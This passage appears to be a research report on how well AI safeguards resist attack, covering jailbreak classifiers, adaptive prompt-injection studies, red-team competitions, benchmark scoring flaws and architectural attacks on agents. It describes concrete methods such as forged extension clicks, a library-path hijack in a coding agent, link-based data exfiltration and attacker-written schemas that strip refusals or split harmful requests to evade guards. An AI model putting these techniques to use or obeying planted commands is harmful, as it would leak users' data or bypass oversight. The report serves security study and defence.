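|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
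| Exchange classifier with a cheap first check | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. The system refused about one request in 2,000. The new classifiers add a little under 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, assuming the old ones added about a quarter, as in 2025.

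The savings are clearer than the gain in resistance. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The tests also used different models and, in some cases, different questions and payments. For the third system in the table, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

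Partial resistance may still matter for a task with many steps. In an illustration by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting detailed help with each step. If the task has ten independent steps, the chance of getting such help with all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This probably overstates the protection, because real attackers can try again or look for help elsewhere.

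### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of effort

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading models and reports what it finds to developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, gave the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The team has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

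The gain applies only to certain kinds of request. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get other harmful material. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on a few severe dangers.

More recent results show no steady rise. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier times, because the subject was different and getting hacking tips needn't involve a universal jailbreak.

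Other testers measure the effort in money. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That would deter a casual user, but not a well-funded group. The estimate is also for finding a jailbreak, and once someone publishes a universal one, other people can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

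## What attack tests show about deployed models

Most tests report an attack success rate, not a cost like FAR.AI's, and that rate can change greatly with the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried a benchmark's standard injection on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and it never worked. When they let software revise the injection and try again, up to 800 times per task, the attack succeeded on 75 per cent of the tasks.

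### What a success rate measures

An attack's success rate depends partly on what the attacker knows. Someone with a model's weights can calculate which changes to a text will help, while someone who sees only the replies has to guess. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers could read the conversation before adding their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger who emails an assistant would normally know neither the conversation nor the exact tool call needed.

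Success rates also depend on how researchers count attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. The paper's own average is higher, at 12.7 per cent, at least partly because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several messages.

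The attacker's goal may be as trivial as making a model print a chosen word or as serious as moving money. In most of the scenarios Dziemian and colleagues tested, the attack also had to stay hidden, so it failed if the agent took the harmful action but told the user about it.

An attack test also needs a way to judge whether the attack worked. A program can check whether an agent made a particular tool call, but written answers usually have to be judged by another language model, which makes mistakes. Automated scoring can also reward the wrong thing. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to repeat a phrase many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This raised its score without showing anything about the defence, so the researchers checked the attacks by hand.

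### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 per cent per attempt, this gives about 63 per cent over 100 attempts, and it passes an even chance at the 69th.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, every attack might succeed on the same 1 per cent of tasks and fail on the rest. The average success rate would still be 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on a single task would be no more likely to succeed than one.

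*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that tries three different injections on each task, shows a milder version of this. On one set of tests, a single injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 15.9 per cent of the time. If the three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 40.5 per cent of tasks, but the measured figure was 33.0 per cent.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But Nasr and colleagues' search software usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, by contrast, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts for all 13 models, perhaps because a crowd keeps producing new ideas. The formula also ignores the possibility that a defender notices the first 99 emails.

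### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argued that most evaluations of defences instead reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run general-purpose attack software with a small budget. They tested 12 published defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that software has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
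- **Training.** StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, target injection, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor look for attacks in the text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON concludes that planted text caused it.

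All the attacks followed the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The automated attacks used token-by-token optimisation, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, all of which are familiar from jailbreaking. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

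The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested, and RPO in 98 per cent. The table compares the search method's success rates on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with those of the benchmark's standard injection.

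| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 mini, standard | GPT-5 mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
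| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Some of the gap between standard and search results comes from repetition, because the search could make up to 800 attempts, while the standard injection is a single template. But the search often needed few attempts. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence took a median of 13, compared with 58 for GPT-5 mini.

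Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no protection. Spotlighting might be a small exception on GPT-5 mini, where the attack success rate was 47 per cent with it and 75 per cent without it, but the researchers ran only one search per scenario and results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

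Human participants collectively beat all 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that they and the search software both faced, while the software beat 69 per cent. Most individual submissions still failed, and only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent succeeded against GPT-5 mini with prompt sandwiching. Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences, because participants differed in skill and chose how much effort to make. For example, 43.7 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting and 28.8 per cent without it, probably because of differences in who was attacking.

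The study tested whether attackers could break these defences, with little regard to the resources required. The search software could use the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. The study left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Public competitions against agents

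The 2025 competition ran from 8 March to 6 April on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a 14-year-old user whose age was available to it. Participants got every model to break its rules on every type of task. Their methods included false system prompts, claims that a new session had begun, and the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues later studied.

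Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. This suggests that agents were worse at resisting text from their tools than text from their users, although the two kinds of attack covered different mixes of scenarios.

The organisers then replayed a selection of successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, when given one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios when given ten. The attacks had all already worked on at least one model, so the results show that attacks carry over between models, but not how quickly a new attacker would find one.

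Dziemian and colleagues' competition, also on Gray Swan's platform, covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

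Every model sometimes failed, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant on average, so the seventeenfold difference is probably due more to how developers train their models than to capability.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. That is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but more skilled or persistent ones might succeed more often, and beginners' failed attempts lower the average.

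The later competition used different models and scenarios, counted individual attempts, and usually required attackers to conceal what they had done, so its results of 8.5 per cent or less do not show a fall from the earlier competition's 27.1 per cent.

### Injections close to the user's own task

Zhang and colleagues' refund cases showed that planted evidence can get past a detector that stops planted commands. Gong and colleagues tested planted commands to produce something close to the right answer. If a user wants an announcement written from notes about a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., a standard test might plant a command to print an unrelated word. Gong and colleagues would instead plant a command to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m.

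The researchers started from a correct answer to each task and had a language model write wrong or harmful variations, along with commands to produce them. Language models and people then checked the variations. Every tested model faced the same attacks, with three attempts per task. The researchers also ran each task without an attack and did not count errors that the model made in that run too.

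The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The first three columns of results cover tasks such as answering questions from a document, and the last two cover agents in AgentDojo.

| Model | Standard injection | Wrong answer | Harmful answer | Agent, standard | Agent, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
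| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% |

The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Sol when it had to write the next line of a program. No standard injection worked, but these attacks made it write the wrong code the attacker had asked for in 56.6 per cent of the tasks. Meta SecAlign's special training was also much less effective against these attacks than against standard ones.

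Some of the attacks counted as successes were harmless. When three experts reviewed a sample of the document-task answers scored as wrong, they agreed that 91.3 per cent were wrong. The agent columns also exaggerate the gap, because a wrong action counted as a success as soon as the agent made the tool call, while a standard injection counted only if it achieved its effect. The comparison on the document tasks is fairer because the same judge scored both kinds of attack. All the models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them might have succeeded more often.

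### Errors in the benchmarks

Gong and colleagues included runs without an attack, which guards against a problem that affects other benchmarks. When Penman ran benchmark items with no injection in them, the scoring sometimes still recorded a successful attack.

The SEP benchmark plants an unrelated question in a document and checks the model's response for a word that would show it had answered the question. The published scoring rule matched that word even inside other words, so "pen" matched "open" and "cat" matched "indicates". In one check with Penman's overlay in place, 18 answers counted as failures, and three of those items also counted as failures when the planted question was absent. Accepting only exact whole words missed real answers, such as "bananas" when the expected word was "banana". A corrected rule raised the overlay's separation score from 97.2 to 98.8 per cent.

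In the TensorTrust benchmark, a model guards a password and should grant access only to someone who gives it. The version that Zverev and colleagues used to test ASIDE dropped 78 per cent of the items because its format did not allow instructions after the attacker's text. Of the 165 items left, 52 did not give the model the password, so it lost marks for refusing a password it had no way to recognise as correct.

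Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will wrongly report a success. If it does so for 0.2 per cent of responses, an attack that stops at the first reported success has about an 18 per cent chance of stopping at a false one within 100 independent attempts. Penman encountered this problem with PIArena, a benchmark that lets an attacking model try about 100 times per item. Its judge reported 69 successes against the overlay on 400 items, but a second judge confirmed only 33. When the search continued past the false successes, the confirmed total rose to 43.

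The automated judges made a larger error when an attacker trained by reinforcement learning was tested against a hardened version of the overlay. They counted 83.6 per cent of items as broken. Penman read every reported success and put the figure at 31.4 per cent, because in the other cases the model had done its task on text the attacker had written.

Penman had an interest in finding errors that made the overlay look worse, and checked only the reported successes in PIArena, so the check could have overlooked successful attacks that weren't reported. But anyone can repeat the check without an injection, which requires only one extra answer per item. Errors of a percentage point or two hardly matter when a defence cuts attack success from 99 per cent to almost nothing, but they matter a great deal when two models both score about 1 per cent.

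### Comparing developers' own figures

Small differences between low attack success rates need careful interpretation in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, because developers test with different attacks. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's card for Grok 4 among evaluations that reuse known attacks. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic has used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns how to attack. A low success rate for known attacks doesn't predict a low rate for Shade.

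Rates from two cards are comparable only if the developers used the same attacks, tasks, number of attempts and judge. They must also have tested the same part of the product, since a filter outside the model can block an attack that would have worked on the model alone. Gong and colleagues' table meets most of these conditions for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both developers have since released newer models.

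### Attacks outside tests

These rates don't measure how often attackers succeed against real users, which also depends on how many people plant injections and how often agents read them. A command planted on a website shows only that somebody tried an attack, and a researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work. Confirming harm requires evidence that an agent followed an injected command and that someone was harmed as a result.

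Dziemian and colleagues cite many demonstrations against products in use. Recorded incidents are much rarer, as Infosecurity Magazine noted when OWASP again ranked prompt injection first. The 2022 hijacking of a recruitment bot was a real attack, but its visible result was embarrassing posts.

The small number of incidents is weak evidence that agents are safe. Users usually see only an agent's final answer, and most of the thousands of successful attacks in the competition were required to leave no sign in it. A victim of the email attack might blame themselves for missing the deadline. Attackers may also have had little reason to target agents while few could spend money or reach private files.

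### Persistent or declining?

Standard injections work much less often than they did. Penman quotes figures from PIArena in which GPT-5 followed 70 per cent of planted commands, Gemini 3 Pro 83 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31 per cent. Gong and colleagues took their standard injections for document tasks from the same benchmark. These succeeded on at most 2.4 per cent of tasks against newer models from the same three companies, even with three attempts. Part of the drop may come from the test, because Gong and colleagues told the models that the retrieved text was untrusted and paired injections with tasks at random. But a fall this large is hard to explain without better training.

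Some attack has worked on every model in these studies. Attackers succeeded against all the agents in both competitions, and models that ignored nearly every standard injection still obeyed many injected commands that stayed close to the user's task. Familiar attacks are working less often, but attackers can still find others that work.

It is less clear whether adaptive attacks are also becoming harder, because none of these studies ran the same adaptive attack on successive generations of models. Dziemian and colleagues plan to publish quarterly updates and hold further competitions, with new scenarios each time. The new scenarios will stop developers from training on the old ones but will also make a trend harder to measure.

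## What makes an attack architectural

The tests described so far mostly involve giving a model some text and recording its response. But some attacks succeed without any mistake by the model, because the fault is in the software around it. Researchers often call these attacks architectural, and they also use the term for attacks that exploit the design of the neural network.

### Two meanings of "architecture"

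In machine learning, architecture usually means the design of a neural network. Most language models are Transformers, which process each token using the tokens before it. Numbers called attention weights determine how much each earlier token counts. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) call their attack "architecture-aware" because it manipulates these weights.

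In software engineering, architecture means the way the parts of a system fit together. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the word in this sense. One of its main examples of an architectural failure is trust inheritance, in which one stage of a system accepts another stage's output without checking it. However, Schwarz sent text to four models with no tools connected and inferred the failures from their replies. This can show that a model wrongly treats decoded text as a request, but not that any component around the model failed.

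In this report, "architectural" refers to software architecture. An architectural attack depends on a flaw in the system around the model, whether or not it also misleads the model. A component has a flaw if it fails to do something it should, such as checking who sent a command, labelling text with its true source or limiting where data can go. Connecting a model to a mailbox is not a flaw in itself, although it gives attackers more to gain.

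### The replacement test and its reverse

Applying this definition requires separating the model's contribution to an attack from the system's. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) provides useful notation for this. An agent is A(m, f), where m is the model and f is the software that builds the first context, carries out tool calls, decides when to stop and formats the answer. In that paper m produces finished text, so it includes the decoder, which is part of the surrounding system in this report.

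The replacement test is specific to this report and is not an established method. It replaces m with a hypothetical ideal model, m*, that always follows its developer's rules and gives each stretch of text only the authority of its role label. Otherwise, m* is no cleverer or more careful than m, and it has access only to the context. If the attack still works on A(m*, f), better obedience to rules and labels would not have prevented it.

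Nobody can build m* today, so a tester has to reason about what it would do. Testing the attack on other real models gives weaker evidence. Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models on the same set of attacks, selected from 194,331 that people had written in an online game. Models that reasoned better were more secure, but larger models were not. These differences show that many of the attacks depended on the policy. But an attack that worked on all 34 models wouldn't prove that the system was at fault, because the models might share a weakness.

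The reverse test keeps the original model and repairs the suspect component, which gives A(m, f*). The repaired component must still work, because removing the email tool, for example, would stop every attack that sends email without showing where the fault was.

Together, the two tests give three classes:

- **Policy only.** The ideal model stops the attack, but no repair to a component does.
- **System only.** Repairing a component stops the attack, but the ideal model does not.
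- **Joint.** Either change stops the attack, because it needs both a misled model and a faulty component.

System-only and joint attacks are architectural. An attack can also survive a change to the model alone or to a component alone, if each has a fault that is enough by itself to let the attack through. Defenders then have to fix both faults.

The table applies the tests to five attacks.

| Attack | With the ideal model | With the component repaired | Class |
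|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak | Fails | Works, because no component was faulty | Policy only |
| Attention-based attack on SecAlign | Fails | Works, because no component was faulty | Policy only |
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Works | Fails | System only |
| Booby-trapped download for a coding agent | Works | Fails | System only, though debatable |
| Leak through Claude's web-fetching tool | Fails | Fails | Joint |

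### Role-play and attention

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) attributes the success of role-play jailbreaks to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. In such a jailbreak, the software correctly labels the request as the user's, and the decoder correctly samples from the model's probabilities. The ideal model would refuse the request, so the attack is policy only.

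This result can change if the product also has a classifier that should have blocked the request. A better classifier would stop the attack without any change to the model, so the attack on the whole product is joint. A tester therefore has to decide in advance what counts as the model. Outsiders often can't separate the model from the safeguards around it, because a call to a commercial model may also pass through the provider's safeguards, as Bazinska and colleagues note.

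The attention-based attack is also policy only, even though it exploits the network's architecture. Pandya and colleagues tried it on models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. Earlier optimisation attacks aimed directly at the attacker's chosen output, using gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect that output. Pandya and colleagues found that such a search did little better than one without gradients.

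Their method, ASTRA, instead looks for tokens that make the model attend to the planted instruction and ignore the rest of the context. A large model has thousands of attention heads, each with its own attention weights. ASTRA focuses on the heads where a small change in attention has the largest effect on the probability of the attacker's output.

The attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time against a Mistral model trained with SecAlign and 57 per cent of the time against a Llama 3 model. These rates were for up to 25 tokens added before the planted instruction, after it or in both places. Longer strings raised the highest rate to about 80 per cent. The attacker needs the model's weights and the full context, and Pandya and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic.

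SecAlign's software correctly put special tokens around the data and removed any copies of those tokens from the data itself. The model had the right boundary in its context but still followed the planted instruction, which the ideal model would have ignored. Knowing how the network was built helped the attacker find the text, but the finished text works through the policy, like any other injection.

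### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude act in the user's browser. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX found that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could give it instructions. Claude for Chrome trusted whatever came from the claude.ai page and didn't check which script had sent it. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, each with a prompt written in advance.

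Manifold Security, another security company, found that this left a gap, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Claude for Chrome prepares one of the nine tasks when the user clicks a certain button on claude.ai. It doesn't check the browser's record of whether a person or a script made the click, so another extension that can run scripts on the page can forge the click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but if the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately.

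The ideal model would do no better than Claude, because a forged click loads the same prompt as a real one, with the user's authority, and nothing in the context reveals the attacker. Manifold's identical results with Opus, Sonnet and Fable support this conclusion, but the identical prompt is the stronger reason because it also applies to untested models. In the reverse test, one line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts would stop the attack with any model. The attack is therefore system only.

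Manifold nevertheless classifies it as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's list. The label fits poorly, because the attacker only chooses which of Anthropic's prompts to run and writes none of the text. The case is closer to Hardy's confused deputy, a compiler that used its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacked them. LayerX likewise called ClaudeBleed a confused-deputy problem.

Manifold reported the missing check on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked a version released on 7 July and found the check still missing, and no patch had appeared by 14 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that Anthropic's earlier fix had limited what other extensions could ask for without restricting which extensions could make requests.

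The same mistake can appear in other products. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Any browser extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

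### The "confused environment" case

A harder case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Since mid-August 2026, it has started by default in Auto Mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise approve. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, describes an attack on this mode.

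The user asks Claude Code to summarise a website, which offers its material as a download of encoded files. Claude Code refuses to run the decoding program supplied with the files and writes its own, which seems safer. However, it runs the new program in the folder that contains the download. The program needs a file from Python's standard library, and Python looks for it in the current folder first. The attacker has put a file with the same name there, so Claude's harmless program loads and runs the attacker's code.

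According to Xakep's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, with success rates of 60 to 80 per cent. He accepts that the sample is small. An attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent would still succeed at least four times in five runs about 9 per cent of the time, but the runs are enough to show that the attack can work. A company commissioned by Anthropic had earlier recorded no successes in 720 injection attempts against Claude models in Auto Mode. The two results are compatible because Rehberger designed a new attack for this target, and it contained no instruction for the model to resist.

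Willison (2026) first discussed the case as prompt injection. He then agreed with a commenter that this was wrong, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the site, and called it "more of a confused environment attack". The common definition of injection that Siu and colleagues summarise supports his correction, since it requires the outside data to contain a prompt. Under Zhang and colleagues' broader definition, it is less clear whether the case counts as injection, because the site was designed to influence how Claude fetched and decoded the files but contained no instructions to do so.

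Bazinska and colleagues' definition of a model vulnerability would probably include this case. They say an attacker exploits such a vulnerability by inserting something into the context that changes the model's output, and the website did change what Claude wrote. But an honest website that offered encoded files would also change the output. The replacement test depends on whether the model broke a rule or gave text too much authority, and Claude did neither. An ideal model that was just as careful could have written the same program and run it in the same folder.

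A more careful model might have used an empty folder. Someone who considers such care a basic part of the model's job could call the attack joint, but the carelessness was an ordinary programming mistake that human programmers also make, not a failure to keep the rules or respect the labels.

For the reverse test, the repair is to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network connections. The attacker's code might still run, but it couldn't read the user's files or contact the attacker's server. To stop an attacker who only wanted to run code inside the isolated area, Python would also have to ignore the current folder when looking for library files. The result of the reverse test therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

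Anthropic does not accept that Auto Mode was faulty. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company regards it as a convenience with a best-effort classifier and says that real protection comes from isolation and network controls. On that view, the mistake is running the agent without them, but a product that starts in Auto Mode by default makes this mistake easy. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's command.

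### A leak that needed two failures

A flaw that Anthropic fixed in 2026 shows how a joint attack works. Claude's chat product has a tool for opening web pages, and an attacker might try to make Claude put private information into a web address and then open it. To prevent this, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. But Willison explains that the tool could also open links on pages it had already opened.

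Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a site that got Claude to follow a series of links. Each link stood for a letter, so the links Claude chose spelled out facts about the user to whoever ran the site. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. An ideal model would have treated the site's request as information rather than an instruction, and would not have revealed the facts. The attack would also have failed if the tool had refused to open the links. Anthropic chose the second remedy and removed the exception that let the tool open them, which closed this route without retraining the model.

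### How architectural attacks extend the older classes

Architectural attacks give injected text new ways into the context. An attacker can use a component that stores a command and delivers it later, or one that passes it on under a more trusted label, so the command needn't be in the page or email that the user asks about. Poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and a record of a model's reasoning replayed in another conversation can all deliver commands this way. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) lists poisoned memory and the forged click among four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July.

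Other architectural attacks block a refusal without having to persuade the model. A refusal is a series of tokens, and software can prevent the model from writing them. For example, software that forces a reply into a fixed structure may not allow a refusal.

The forged click shows that harm can occur even when nobody has misled the model. A monitor that read the prompt would find only text that Anthropic had written. Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, told CyberScoop that ClaudeBleed showed why monitoring agents at the prompt layer is "fundamentally insufficient". Part of the ClaudeBleed demonstration did rely on deceiving the model, because LayerX removed labels around sensitive information on the page before asking Claude to share files.

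Research has concentrated on the model's inputs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66 per cent dealt mainly with what it calls the perception layer, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only 4.7 per cent dealt with the action layer, which includes tool misuse and escapes from isolated environments. These layers don't correspond exactly to the three classes, because a misled model can also misuse a tool. The figures also don't measure how often each kind of attack causes harm.

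### Is every injection architectural?

One objection to these classes is that every prompt injection needs a system that mixes text from different sources. *A2AS* (2025) attributes injection to a design that places trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same context window without clear boundaries. If that mixing is a flaw in the surrounding system, every injection is architectural and the policy-only class contains no injections.

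Mixing is necessary for injection but not sufficient. When the email assistant reads a correctly labelled message containing a planted command, the ideal model receives the same mixture as a real one and ignores the command. A repair couldn't remove the mixing either, because the assistant has to read outside text to answer questions about email. An injection of this kind is therefore normally policy only.

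*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) lists prompt injection among vulnerabilities of the model and says that these need architectural solutions. A system's designer can use software to limit the damage from a fault in the model, for instance by requiring approval before an assistant sends anything.

The objection does hold for applications that paste retrieved text into the user's message. The ideal model would obey a stranger's command there, because the command is labeled as the user's. Correcting the label might not be enough with a real model, since Ye and colleagues found that models often treat text as the user's because of its style. Either the wrong label or the model's reliance on style could then let the attack through, so developers would need to fix both.

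The classes also depend on what people expect a component to do. An email tool that sends messages without approval might now seem convenient. If engineers came to regard approval as essential, its absence would be a flaw, and an injection that exploited it would move from the policy-only class to the joint class. Hossain and colleagues already take a stricter view, blaming the insecurity of agents on "architectural coupling", which is isolation so weak that a failure in one layer can spread to the others.

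## Attacks through decoding and conversation state

The software around a language model chooses each token of a reply and supplies the stored conversation the model reads before continuing. A flaw in either step can change the system's behavior without changing what the model has learned. Researchers have found such flaws in software that forces replies into a fixed format, in a method for speeding up decoding, and in the way providers handle a model's hidden reasoning.

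### How structured output can remove a refusal

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed format. The email assistant's software, for example, can send a message only if the reply contains an address in the right place. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, but models sometimes get it wrong. Structured output guarantees the format. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and what each may hold. Software then turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text is valid.

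The decoder then applies the grammar one token at a time, which researchers call constrained decoding. Before each choice, it compares the text written so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(x) = p(x) / (total probability of the permitted tokens), if the grammar permits x

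p′(x) = 0, if it does not

Suppose a model responding to a harmful request gives a total probability of 0.97 to tokens that begin a refusal, 0.01 to tokens that begin a compliant answer and 0.02 to all others. If the grammar excludes the refusal tokens, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.03. Dividing each by that total gives compliance a probability of about 0.33 and the other tokens about 0.67. Compliance is now about 33 times as likely, although the model's own estimates haven't changed.

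Most schemas are less restrictive than this. If the reply has a free text field, the model can write a refusal there. It can't refuse if every field must be, for example, a number or a choice from a fixed list. Developers can cause this problem by accident, and can avoid it by adding an option to decline.

### Schemas written by an attacker

In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who write the schema themselves. These attackers are customers of a provider's API who can send both a prompt and a schema but can't see the model's weights. People using a finished chatbot usually can't supply a schema.

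Besides removing refusals, these attacks use the grammar to force text of the attacker's choice into the reply. The grammar then allows free text, and the model continues from the forced words, which now appear under its own role label. Qi and colleagues similarly supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, but a schema can force text at several points in a reply.

In one version, the attacker puts the harmful request in the schema and keeps the prompt harmless. This succeeded on 95.8 to 100 per cent of requests against nine models protected by JBShield, a defence that looks for jailbreaks in prompts. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checked the schema as well as the prompt, the average success rate on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 95.8 to 7.9 per cent.

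In the other version, the attacker divides the request between the prompt and the schema. Neither part looks harmful alone, and the model has to combine them. Average success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b ranged from 94.3 to 99.5 per cent. The researchers then used GPT-4o as a guard to check the prompt and schema together before another copy of GPT-4o answered. The attack still succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time. By comparison, the best prompt filter cut the success rate of the strongest prompt-only attack from 96 to 26 per cent. When the attacker sent the two parts in separate messages, the guard detected only 5.3 per cent of attacks, because it checked one request at a time.

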